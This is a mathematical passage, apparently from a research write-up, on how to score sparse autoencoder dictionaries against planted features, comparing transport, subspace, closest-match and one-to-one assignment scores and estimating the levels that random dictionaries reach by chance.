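| Transport, $p = 1$ | yes | yes | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Transport, $p = 2$ | yes | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Transport distance depends on the proportion of the weight on each direction, not on the number of copies. The dictionaries $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, a, b, b\}$ are at distance zero, because both place half of the weight on each direction. An SAE that learned every true direction exactly twice would therefore have a perfect score. Two dictionaries of the same size are at distance zero only if they agree up to order and sign.

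### Weights that follow firing frequency

The weights can be unequal. Chevallier and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the weights could reflect how often each direction occurs in the data or how much it contributes to the signal's energy. For an SAE, a latent that fires on every tenth token would then count more than one that fires once in a million, and dead latents would not affect the score.

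However, such weights can hide errors that one-to-one matching exposes. Suppose $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ fire equally often and never together. The merged direction $w_1$ fires whenever $e_1$ or $e_2$ does, so its weight is two thirds. Suppose $w_2$ and $w_3$ split the occurrences of $e_3$ equally, so each has weight one sixth. All the weight of $e_1$ and $e_2$ can now move to $w_1$, as it would in a closest-match score, and the weight of $e_3$ splits between its two copies. The distance with $p = 1$ falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and almost all of the remainder comes from the 45-degree error in $w_1$. If $w_3$ were an exact duplicate of $e_3$, it would add nothing to the distance.

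Frequency weights are suitable for measuring how well the learned directions cover what occurs in the data. Equal weights are better for checking whether each feature has its own latent.

### Directions that are really subspaces

Some dictionary elements are matrices with more than one column. In a recording from 22 electrodes, for example, a recurring pattern consists of 22 simultaneous curves. Chevallier and colleagues (2013) compare such elements by the subspaces that their columns span. The set of all subspaces of a given dimension is a Grassmannian manifold, and distances on it depend only on the *principal angles* between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $W$ are orthonormal bases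 of the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top} W$ are the cosines of these angles.

Several formulas combine the angles $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ into one number. The table gives each formula's value for two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular, and for two planes with both angles at 45 degrees.

| Distance | Formula | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | $\sqrt{\sum_k \theta_k^2}$ | 1.57 | 1.11 |
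| Chordal | $\sqrt{\sum_k \sin^2 \theta_k}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Fubini–Study | $\arccos \prod_k \cos \theta_k$ | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| Binet–Cauchy | $\sqrt{1 - \prod_k \cos^2 \theta_k}$ | 1 | 0.87 |
| Spectral | $\min_k \sin \theta_k$ | 0 | 0.71 |

The spectral distance is not a metric, since it is zero for any two subspaces that share a line. The other four are metrics on subspaces. The Fubini–Study and Binet–Cauchy distances reach their maximum as soon as one angle is 90 degrees, so two planes that meet at a right angle along a shared line are as far apart as two completely orthogonal planes. Chevallier and colleagues compute the Fubini–Study distance as $\arccos \det(U^{\top} W)$, but the formula needs the absolute value of the determinant. If $U$ and $W$ are bases of the same plane with opposite orientations, the determinant is $-1$ and the formula gives a distance of $\pi$ instead of zero.

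Any of the four metrics can replace $g$ in the Hausdorff or transport distance. If each element is a single direction, there is only one angle, and the chordal distance is its sine. For elements that are matrices, the resulting distance between dictionaries is a pseudo-metric that ignores any change of basis within an element, much as the block version of the Amari index does.

The 2013 paper tested these distances on a synthetic dictionary of 135 elements, each with 10 components of 20 samples. The learner trained on 2,000 signals that each combined three elements. When every occurrence of an element had its own random rotation, a transport distance based on Euclidean costs did not reflect the learner's progress, while one based on chordal costs improved smoothly from iteration to iteration. The Hausdorff distance was much less informative in these tests. With Euclidean costs and unrotated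 elements, it hardly changed during training, even though the learner recovered about 70% of the dictionary.

Chevallier and colleagues also applied the method to brain recordings, for which no true dictionary exists. Nine people imagined movements on two days, and the researchers learned a separate small dictionary for each person, day and type of movement. Clustering the 18 recordings by transport distance mostly separated them by day, and only two recordings from the first day ended up in clusters dominated by the second. Part of any such distance may come from the training algorithm, since two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries.

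### The 2014 recovery experiment

In 2014, Chevallier and colleagues compared the transport distance with the detection rate and the mean angle on planted directions. They drew 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 signals, each a random combination of three directions. They added Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 30, 20 and 10 decibels and repeated the experiment 15 times. They ran an online dictionary learner for 25 iterations, starting from randomly chosen signals, and computed all three measures after each iteration.

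The detection rate at 0.99 stayed at zero for the first few iterations, then rose abruptly and fluctuated, except at 10 decibels, where it remained at zero. The two distances correctly showed some similarity from the beginning, because each starting signal already contained three true directions. They also tracked the learner's early progress, which the detection rate did not reflect. The transport distance varied less between repeats than the mean angle, and unlike the mean angle, it hardly changed with the noise level.

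The comparison with the detection rate is convincing. A learned direction that moves from 40 to 10 degrees away from the truth has improved a great deal, but a score with a cutoff at 8 degrees doesn't change. The comparison with the mean angle is harder to interpret. Chevallier and colleagues count the transport distance's insensitivity to noise as an advantage, but noise presumably makes the learned directions worse, and a good distance should reflect that. A small spread is not evidence of accuracy either, because a constant score has no spread. A better test would have perturbed the true dictionary by known amounts and checked which distance tracked the perturbation most closely.

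The paper also contains two statements that don't fit its own definitions. After defining the transport distance as a minimum over plans, it states that every entry of the plan $T$ equals $1/(mm')$, where $m$ and $m'$ are the sizes of the two dictionaries. Then there would be nothing to minimise, and the distance would be the average cost over all pairs. The true dictionary in the running example would be at a distance of 0.94 from itself and 0.96 from the learned one. Chevallier's published code, in *mdla/dict_metrics.py*, confirms that the plan is optimised. It fixes only the weight of each direction, at $1/m$ and $1/m'$, and uses a linear programming solver to find the plan. The statement in the paper was probably meant to describe these equal weights.

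The other statement, that the mean angle is an $\ell_\infty$ metric (one that depends on the largest error) and is therefore sensitive to outliers, applies to the Hausdorff distance instead. The formula for the mean angle uses a maximum only to find each direction's closest match, and then averages the angles, both in the paper and in the code. Suppose that two dictionaries of 50 directions agree except for one direction in each, which is 60 degrees from its closest match. These two directions raise the mean angle by only 1.2 degrees, but they raise the Hausdorff distance from 0 to 1.

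The code raises further doubts about the comparison, although it may differ from the version behind the paper's plots. Its function for the mean angle omits the absolute value, so it counts a learned direction with the wrong sign as an error. In the running example it returns 43 degrees instead of 25. Its transport function has an option that divides subspace-based distances by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 4.5 for the 20-dimensional test data. The largest chordal distance between single directions is 1, so the rescaled result can never exceed 0.22, however bad the dictionary is. The paper defines its distance with $g$, which the option does not rescale, but if the plots used the chordal version, the rescaling would explain much of the small spread and the insensitivity to noise.

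The transport function also gives wrong results for dictionaries of different sizes, because it lists the costs column by column and the constraints row by row, which attaches costs to the wrong pairs. For $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, a, b\}$, the correct distance with $g$ is 0.24, but the code returns 0.47. When the sizes are equal, the mismatch only swaps the roles of the two dictionaries and leaves the distance unchanged. To work on SAEs of different widths, the function would need to list the costs row by row too.

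## Which errors the closest match hides and the one-to-one score shows

The K-SVD toolbox distance, the mean angle and the Hausdorff distance let several directions match the same partner, while the assignment score does not. For two dictionaries of the same size, we can calculate exactly how much difference this makes and which errors cause it.

### What the gap measures

Write $R$ for the closest-match score from true to learned, $L$ for the closest-match score from learned to true, and $M$ for the assignment score. We already know from the dual prices that $M$ cannot exceed $R$ or $L$. To see when the scores are equal, we can compare them row by row. For any full matching $\pi$ and any true direction $t_i$,

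$$C_{i\pi(i)} \le \max_j C_{ij},$$

and averaging over the rows for the best matching gives $M \le R$. Columns work the same way for $L$.

For $M$ to equal $R$, the inequality must be an equality in every row, so the best matching must pair every true direction with a nearest neighbour. A matching uses no learned direction twice, so these neighbours are all different. Conversely, if we can choose a nearest neighbour for each true direction without using any learned direction twice, the choices form a full matching with mean cosine $R$, and $M$ cannot be smaller than that. (There is only something to choose when a row has a tie for its maximum.)

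If $\pi^*$ is the best matching, the gap is

$$R - M = \frac{1}{d} \sum_i \Big( \max_j C_{ij} - C_{i\pi^*(i)} \Big).$$

Each term is the drop in cosine for $t_i$ when the matching pairs its nearest neighbour with another true direction. The gap therefore measures the similarity lost because each direction can be matched only once, and we can trace it to particular directions. In the running example, the gap between 0.80 and 0.66 comes entirely from $e_2$, whose nearest neighbour $w_1$ is matched to $e_1$. From the learned side, the gap between 0.89 and 0.66 comes entirely from $w_3$, which has a cosine of 0.96 with $e_3$ but is matched to $e_2$.

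Paulo and Belrose see the same thing in trained SAEs, where a latent has a higher cosine under closest matching than under one-to-one matching when its closest counterpart is already paired with another latent.

### One error at a time

The running example has two faults. To separate them, we keep the true directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ but put them in a space with at least four dimensions, so that a learned direction can be orthogonal to all three.

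Start with a duplicate. The learner finds $e_1$, finds $e_2$ twice, and never finds $e_3$:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every learned direction is a true one, so $L$ is 1 and does not show the error. The true direction $e_3$ has no learned counterpart, so $R$ and $M$ are both 0.67.

A merged direction has the opposite effect. Suppose $w_1$ lies halfway between $e_1$ and $e_2$, $w_2$ is $e_3$, and $w_3$ belongs to a dead latent that points along the fourth dimension:

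| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| $e_2$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When each true feature is matched to its closest learned one, $w_1$ is counted twice and $R$ is 0.80. The assignment score counts $w_1$ only once and is 0.57. $L$ is also 0.57, because the dead latent contributes a zero.

When the learned dictionary has as many latents as there are features, each duplicate latent leaves one feature without a latent of its own, and each latent that merges two features frees another latent. In a dictionary with both faults, the freed latent can be the duplicate. This is why the running example scores well both when each feature is matched to its closest latent and when each latent is matched to its closest feature.

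Small errors in every direction are a different matter. Rotate the three true directions together by 10 degrees about the diagonal $(1, 1, 1)$, so that each moves by about 8 degrees:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.990 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| $e_2$ | 0.105 | 0.990 | 0.095 |
| $e_3$ | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.990 |

All three scores are 0.99 because each direction's nearest neighbour is its own counterpart. More generally, if distinct features are a fixed margin apart, small perturbations cannot change the optimal assignment, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses in a proof about encoder and decoder matchings. The triangle inequality for angles gives an explicit condition. If every learned direction is within $\theta$ of its own true direction, and no two true directions are within $2\theta$ of each other, then each direction's nearest neighbour is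 its counterpart and the gap is zero.

This margin is large in high dimensions. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature averages about 0.15, or 81 degrees. So errors of up to about 40 degrees would cause no competition around a typical feature. A zero gap is also not evidence that the learned directions are accurate. If we rotate the three directions by 60 degrees instead of 10, each learned direction is 48 degrees from the nearest true one, and all three scores are 0.67.

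Next, suppose the learner splits $e_1$ into two finer variants, 26 degrees to either side of it, finds $e_2$ and misses $e_3$:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $e_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here $L$ is 0.93, while $R$ and $M$ are 0.63. A duplicate produces the same pattern, and no score based on this table can distinguish a useful refinement from a duplicate.

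Activations can distinguish a split latent from exact duplicates even when the decoder cosines are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models a split in which all the variants have the same decoder direction but each fires on its own share of the inputs. If a variant carries a fraction $q$ of the broad latent's energy (its mean squared activation), the similarity between the two latents' activations is $\sqrt{q}$. Each half of an even split therefore has a similarity of 0.707 with the broad latent, while a true duplicate, which fires on all the same inputs in proportion, has a similarity of 1.

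Absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays silent when a more specific one is present, causes no gap at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out a small model in which $e_2$ fires only when $e_1$ does, both at strength 1. A learner can keep one latent along $e_1$ and point another along $e_1 + e_2$, which then reconstructs the joint input alone. The reconstruction is still perfect and the L1 penalty is lower. With unit-length columns, the joint input costs 1.41 instead of 2. Adding a correct latent for $e_3$ gives

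| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1 | 0.707 | 0 |
| $e_2$ | 0 | 0.707 | 0 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and all three scores are 0.90. The latent $w_2$ is as much a mixture as any merged direction, but $e_1$ has a better partner, so nothing competes for it.

The scores for all of these errors are:

| Learned dictionary | True to learned ($R$) | Learned to true ($L$) | Assignment ($M$) |
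|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, another feature missing | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Merged direction and a dead latent | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Feature split in two, another missing | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Absorbed feature | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two copies of one merged direction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

For every dictionary except the running example, the assignment score equals the lower of the two closest-match scores, $R$ and $L$. That lower score is therefore enough to detect a lone duplicate or a lone merger without solving an assignment problem. One-to-one matching is needed when a dictionary has both faults in different places.

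When both faults affect the same features, one-to-one matching also fails to detect the competition between those features. Suppose two latents both point halfway between $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a third finds $e_3$. Each of $e_1$ and $e_2$ can be matched to its own copy at 0.707, so the closest-match and one-to-one scores are equal. A 45-degree rotation in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ produces the same matrix of absolute cosines, although its two directions span the plane and the two copies span only a line. Absolute cosines between the dictionaries therefore can't distinguish these cases, but cosines within the learned dictionary would reveal the duplicate.

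### Why the gap closes near perfect recovery

Suppose the dictionaries have the same size, no two true directions lie on the same line, and the true-to-learned score $R$ is 1. Then every true direction has a learned direction on its own line. One learned direction cannot lie on two different lines, so the $d$ true directions have $d$ different partners, and the one-to-one score $M$ is also 1.

If the true directions are orthogonal, we can also say how large the gap may be just short of perfection. Suppose $m$ of them share the nearest neighbour $w$. Their squared cosines with $w$ add up to at most 1, so the cosines themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{m}$, which is at least $m - \sqrt{m}$ short of a perfect total. If we pair $w$ with the true direction that has the largest cosine, the others lose at most $(m-1)/\sqrt{m}$ between them. The ratio of the loss to the shortfall is then at most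 $(\sqrt{m}+1)/m$, which is largest for $m = 2$, where it is about 1.21. Adding up over all the shared neighbours gives

$$R - M \le 1.21\,(1 - R).$$

The merged direction with the dead latent reaches this bound exactly. A true-to-learned score of 0.95 guarantees an assignment score of at least 0.89, but a score of 0.5 guarantees nothing. The guarantee is weaker for an overcomplete dictionary because its true directions overlap. If a learner merges two directions with a cosine of 0.15 between them, the ratio for that pair is 1.57.

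Requiring a one-to-one matching therefore matters most when recovery is partial, as it usually is in experiments with SAEs. It also matters whenever a paper reports closest matches from learned to true directions, because a perfect $L$ does not guarantee a high $M$. If all $d$ latents learn $e_1$, then $L = 1$, but $M$ is only $1/d$ when the true directions are orthogonal.

When comparing two trained dictionaries, the guarantee doesn't hold in either direction, because either may contain duplicates. For example, the earlier pair $\{a, a, b\}$ and $\{a, b, b\}$ has perfect closest-match scores but an assignment score of 0.67.

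### Counting repeated targets

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports repeated targets as a separate number called *feature uniqueness*. For each latent $j$, let $i^*(j)$ be the true feature with the highest absolute cosine. With $d'$ latents, uniqueness is the number of different features among these best matches, divided by the number of latents:

$$U = \frac{|\{ i^*(1), \dots, i^*(d') \}|}{d'}.$$

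In the running example, $w_2$ and $w_3$ both have $e_3$ as their best match, so $U = 2/3$.

The benchmark needs this number because it also tests each latent as a classifier for its best-matching feature and averages the results over latents. That average is a learned-to-true score. An SAE whose latents all detected one feature perfectly would get a perfect average but a uniqueness close to zero.

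For dictionaries of equal size, uniqueness also limits the gap. Pair each feature that appears among the best matches with its closest latent. This fills a share $U$ of the matching without any loss, and each of the remaining latents loses at most 1, so

$$L - M \le 1 - U.$$

The duplicate in the table reaches this limit, with 0.33 on both sides.

The gap can be small even when uniqueness is low. For example, if the true directions are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the latents are $(0.720, 0.694)$ and $(0.710, 0.704)$, both latents are closest to $e_1$. Uniqueness is then only 0.5, but the gap is 0.003 because the second latent is almost as close to $e_2$.

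Uniqueness also doesn't measure how good the matches are. A merged direction counts as a full target, and the rotation about the diagonal could reach 50 degrees without lowering $U$ from 1. If each latent is about equally likely to be closest to any feature, even a random dictionary of the same size as the true one has a uniqueness of about 0.63. For the 4,096 latents and 16,384 features that the benchmark recommends, the figure is around 0.88, because collisions are rarer when there are more features than latents. Uniqueness can therefore reveal gross duplication, but a score of 0.9 on this benchmark doesn't indicate success.

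### Matching and semi-matching in convolutional networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared closest matches with one-to-one matchings in neural networks well before SAEs, in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random initialisations and measured how strongly each unit's activations in one network correlated with those of each unit in another. They then matched each unit to the one it correlated with most, which graph theorists call a *semi-matching*, and separately found the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They note in a footnote that the semi-matching's total is always at least as high.

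For most of the 96 filters in the first convolutional layer, closest matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner, especially where the correlation was high. Where they chose differently, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of filters to span the same subspace. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, five pairs can match well, but the sixth filter has to be paired with one that is almost unrelated.

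Such a mismatch hardly affects the mean. If the sixth filter's correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.05, the average over 96 filters would drop by less than 0.01. The mismatch is obvious in a plot of the individual pairs, which is how Li and colleagues found the pattern. They took maximum correlations only for filters in the first network, so five filters in the first network and six in the second might not have produced a gap.

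Competition explains only part of the disagreement. Even under the semi-matching, first-layer correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some filters had no close counterpart. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

To test the subspace explanation, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty on the number of units used. In the first layer, the predictions used an average of 4.7 units and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, they used an average of 2.5 units. This supports the idea that small groups of filters correspond to each other when single filters do not. The predictions for the three deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, so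 the explanation is untested in those layers, where the disagreement was greatest.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses "one-to-one" for a scheme that assigns each human-labelled concept the latent that best predicts it. As written, the rule lets two concepts share a latent, so it is a semi-matching rather than a one-to-one matching.

### When one latent per feature is the wrong target

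One-to-one scores can also penalise differences that aren't necessarily errors. In the face filter example, if six filters in one network span the same subspace as five in the other, the matching still penalises the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a comparison of SAEs has to allow for features that only one of the dictionaries splits.

Splitting often looks like refinement. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines it as replacing a broad neuron with several specific ones that barely overlap and together cover the same inputs. By that definition, splitting loses nothing, and the finer dictionary may be more informative. Splitting may also have no natural stopping point. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a second SAE trained on the 49,152 decoder columns of a first. According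 to Shi and colleagues, about four active latents per column explained 55% of the columns' variance. If many latents are combinations of simpler directions, the number of latents a feature should have depends on the level of detail we want.

An SAE may split a feature only because doing so lowers the loss. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* drew data from an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. An SAE with 1,000 suitably randomised latents had a lower total loss than the best SAE with two. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that their SAEs spread one binary attribute, a position in the sentence, over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of examples and had no clear meaning of its own. The split latents were more similar across random seeds and datasets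 than expected by chance, so reproducibility does not prove that a split is meaningful.

Whether the one-to-one standard is fair therefore depends on what the experimenter knows about the target. If the uniqueness theorem applies, a learner that splits one feature into several variants and misses another feature has failed, even if the variants look sensible.

Some planted dictionaries do not meet the theorem's spark condition. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) planted 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane, and activated eight at a time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while the theorem needs more than 16. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although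 the subspaces these latents spanned were more alike across runs than expected by chance. An assignment score counts the 20 directions as ordinary failures, but the data may not determine them. A distance between subspaces would be a better test for that part of the dictionary.

Whether a merged latent is an error depends on where the experimenter plants the features. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may represent two correlated features with one direction. If the experimenter plants features in the network's inputs and trains an SAE on its activations, a merged latent can describe the network correctly while not matching the planted features. A merged latent can't be excused this way when the experimenter builds the activations directly from the planted directions, as in most of the tests described so far.

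With a real language model there is no list of true features to check against, and a more permissive comparison can be useful. Suvorikova and colleagues use a transport plan in which each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy. In their idealised model of absorption, the plan sends a fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent's weight to the latent that absorbed it, and the rest to the general latent's proper counterpart. This $\varphi$ equals the fraction of the general latent's energy that was absorbed. A one-to-one matching would give two pairs and no fraction. However, the result holds when the plan covers only the latents involved, and in a full dictionary all the others compete for the same weight.

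A split can still be penalized when weight may be shared among several variants. If the penalty is computed from activations, moving weight to a variant with a fraction $q$ of the energy adds $2(1 - \sqrt{q})$ per unit of weight, out of a maximum of 2. Even a perfect split therefore has a penalty of 0.59 for two equal halves and 1.37 for ten equal parts. If the penalty is computed from decoder directions, it is zero for variants that share a direction, including useless duplicates.

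It seems better to keep the one-to-one score and investigate the gap between it and the closest-match score than to switch to a more lenient score. The matching shows which latents lose the most cosine similarity, and their activations help distinguish duplicates from splits. Latents that fire on the same inputs are duplicates. If they divide the inputs between them, they are a split, and someone has to read the examples to judge it.

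## Unequal sizes, chance agreement and correlated features

An assignment score of 0.7 can mean excellent recovery in one experiment and almost none in another, because the score also depends on the sizes of the two dictionaries, the dimension of the space and, if researchers match activations instead of directions, how the features vary together.

### Dividing by the smaller size

Let $S$ be the total cosine of the best matching between $N$ true directions and $L$ latents. The assignment score is $S / \min(N, L)$, which is the larger of $S/N$ and $S/L$. The ratio $S/N$ is low when the dictionary misses true directions, and $S/L$ is low when it contains useless latents. Because the score takes the larger ratio, it does not penalize latents left unmatched when $L > N$, or true directions left unmatched when $L < N$.

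Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their 16,384 planted directions, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. If each latent exactly matched a different planted direction, the assignment score would be 1, even though the SAE would miss 12,288 directions (75%). The base firing probabilities in the benchmark range from 0.4 to 0.0005, so missing the common directions would matter much more than missing the rare ones. The score would be the same in either case.

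With more latents than true directions, the surplus latents are free. Adding latents can't lower the score, because every earlier matching is still available, and it may raise the score by offering better partners. With fewer latents than true directions, deleting the latent with the worst match raises the score. The three planted directions of the running example show both effects:

| Learned dictionary | Total cosine | Divided by smaller size | Divided by larger size |
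|---|---|---|---|
| $w_2$ only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1.707 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ | 1.987 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_3$ and nine duplicates | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the larger size corrects the ranking in the first three rows. It treats each unmatched direction as a pair with a cosine of zero, so the highest possible score is the smaller size divided by the larger. This maximum is 0.25 for the recommended SAEs, which makes the scores awkward to read but doesn't affect comparisons between SAEs of the same width. When widths differ, reporting $S/N$ and $S/L$ separately, along with the number of unmatched directions on each side, is clearer because it distinguishes a narrow, accurate dictionary from a wide one with many unnecessary directions.

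Transport offers another solution. The balanced version gives a perfect score to a dictionary that contains every true direction twice, but an *unbalanced* version gives every direction a weight of 1 and lets weight go unmatched at a price. If the price is $\lambda_t$ for a true direction and $\lambda_w$ for a latent, the cost of a matching $M$ with $|M|$ pairs is

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in M} g_{ij} + \lambda_t\,(N - |M|) + \lambda_w\,(L - |M|),$$

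where $g_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance from before. A pair is worth making only if $g_{ij} < \lambda_t + \lambda_w$. The Hungarian algorithm still finds the optimum if we add dummy rows and columns that carry the prices.

With both unmatched penalties, $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_w$, at 0.5, directions more than 60 degrees apart stay unmatched. In the running example, the matching pairs $e_1$ with $w_1$ and $e_3$ with $w_2$, leaves $e_2$ and $w_3$ unmatched, and gives a total distance of $0.77 + 0 + 1 = 1.77$. A dictionary with $w_2$ alone would total only 1, because adding the merged direction $w_1$ raises the total at these penalties. Raising $\lambda_t$ to 1 and lowering $\lambda_w$ to 0.1 reverses the order, giving 1.87 for the full dictionary and 2 for $w_2$ alone. The penalties express a judgement about how bad a missed feature is compared with a useless latent, so the experimenter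 should state them.

### What random directions score

A random dictionary has some cosine similarity with any other dictionary, and the matching picks out the largest similarities. The *chance level* is the score when the learned directions are random, and we can calculate it from the distribution of a single cosine.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random unit vectors in $p$ dimensions, which is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{p-2}$. Changing variables to $t = |\cos\theta|$ gives the density

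$$f_p(t) = \frac{2\,\Gamma(p/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((p-1)/2)}\,(1 - t^2)^{(p-3)/2}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The cosine has mean zero and variance $1/p$ before we take its absolute value, and for large $p$ it is close to normal. If $F_p$ is the cumulative distribution, the nearest of $m$ random directions has an average cosine of

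$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - F_p(t)^m\big)\,dt.$$

In three dimensions the density is constant, so the absolute cosine is uniform between 0 and 1, and its average for the nearest of three random directions is $3/4$. The running example's closest-match score from true to learned was only slightly higher, at 0.80. From learned to true, the example scored 0.89, compared with an average of 0.83 for the largest absolute coordinate of a random unit vector.

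The assignment score of the running example is no better than chance. Matching random latents to true directions one at a time gives a lower limit for the chance level. The first latent is matched to the direction of its largest coordinate, which averages 0.83. The second is matched using the larger of its two remaining coordinates, which averages 0.71, and the third has only one coordinate left, which averages 0.50. The mean is 0.68, and the best matching scores at least as high. The dictionary in the running example scores 0.66, although one of its latents is exactly right up to sign.

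### Sixteen directions in eight dimensions

The chance level is harder to calculate for 16 true and 16 learned directions in 8 dimensions, the setting Song and colleagues use. The following estimate is a hand calculation, not a published figure.

The density is $f_8(t) = \frac{32}{5\pi}(1 - t^2)^{5/2}$. Integrating it gives $F_8(0.5) = 0.830$, $F_8(0.6) = 0.912$, $F_8(0.7) = 0.964$ and $F_8(0.8) = 0.990$. The 16th powers of these values are 0.05, 0.23, 0.56 and 0.86, so the nearest of 16 random directions usually has a cosine between 0.5 and 0.8. The integral above comes to 0.68, which is the chance level of the closest-match score. The assignment score must average less.

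We can get a lower limit by matching the rows one at a time, giving each row the best column still available. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (Lifshits and Tadevosian, 2021) uses this greedy method for tables of independent normal values, and *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) applies it to other distributions. The first row gets the best of 16 cosines, the next gets the best of 15, and the last gets the only one left. Averaging the integral over $m = 16, 15, \dots, 1$ gives 0.58.

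A result by Aldous (2000), in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, helps to narrow the range between 0.58 and 0.68. Aldous derives the distribution of the matched costs in a large table of independent random costs. If we scale the costs so that a row has on average $u$ entries below $u$, for small $u$, integrating his density shows that the share of matched pairs with a cost below $u$ is

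$$1 - \frac{u}{e^u - 1}.$$

To use this, we give each cosine $t$ the cost $16\,(1 - F_8(t))$, which is the expected number of higher cosines in a row of 16. Converting the distribution of costs back into cosines gives a mean of 0.61. This assumes an infinitely large table. For finite tables, a formula quoted by Lifshits and Tadevosian gives an average cost of about 1.39 with 16 rows, compared with 1.64 in the limit. Reducing all the costs by the same ratio raises the mean cosine to 0.63.

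The estimate is approximate because the entries of a cosine matrix are not fully independent, and because the matching with the lowest total cost may not have the highest total cosine. But it is close enough to show that the 0.63 Song and colleagues report for their standard SAE in this setting is not evidence of recovery. A simulation with a few thousand random dictionaries would determine the estimate to two decimal places.

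### Sixteen thousand directions in 768 dimensions

High dimensions lower the chance level considerably. In 768 dimensions a cosine is nearly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. The largest of $m$ absolute values is roughly the largest of $2m$ signed ones, so the approximation for normal maxima that Lifshits and Tadevosian use becomes

$$a - \frac{\log\log(2m) + \log 4\pi}{2a} + \frac{0.577}{a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{2\log(2m)},$$

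in units of one standard deviation. With $m = 16{,}384$ the three terms are 4.56, 0.53 and 0.13, for a total of 4.15 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's planted directions have about the same average cosine with their nearest neighbours.

Requiring one-to-one matches barely changes the average here. Lifshits and Tadevosian prove that in a square table of independent normal values, the mean of the best matching and the mean of the row maxima both grow like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Using the distribution from Aldous in the approximation removes its last term and lowers the average from 0.150 to about 0.145. With only 4,096 random latents, each has at least 12,289 unused planted directions available, so their assignment score is again about 0.15.

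| True directions | Random latents | Dimensions | Closest match, true to learned | Assignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (orthogonal) | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.68 | about 0.63 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 768 | 0.150 | 0.145 |

The third row shows the effect of using a score that does not penalize surplus latents. With 4,096 random latents in 8 dimensions, every true direction has a latent close to it, so the score is close to what perfect recovery would give.

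One way to make scores from different settings comparable is to report $(\text{score} - \text{chance}) / (1 - \text{chance})$, which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect recovery. A score of 0.80 becomes 0.46 for 16 directions in 8 dimensions and 0.77 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

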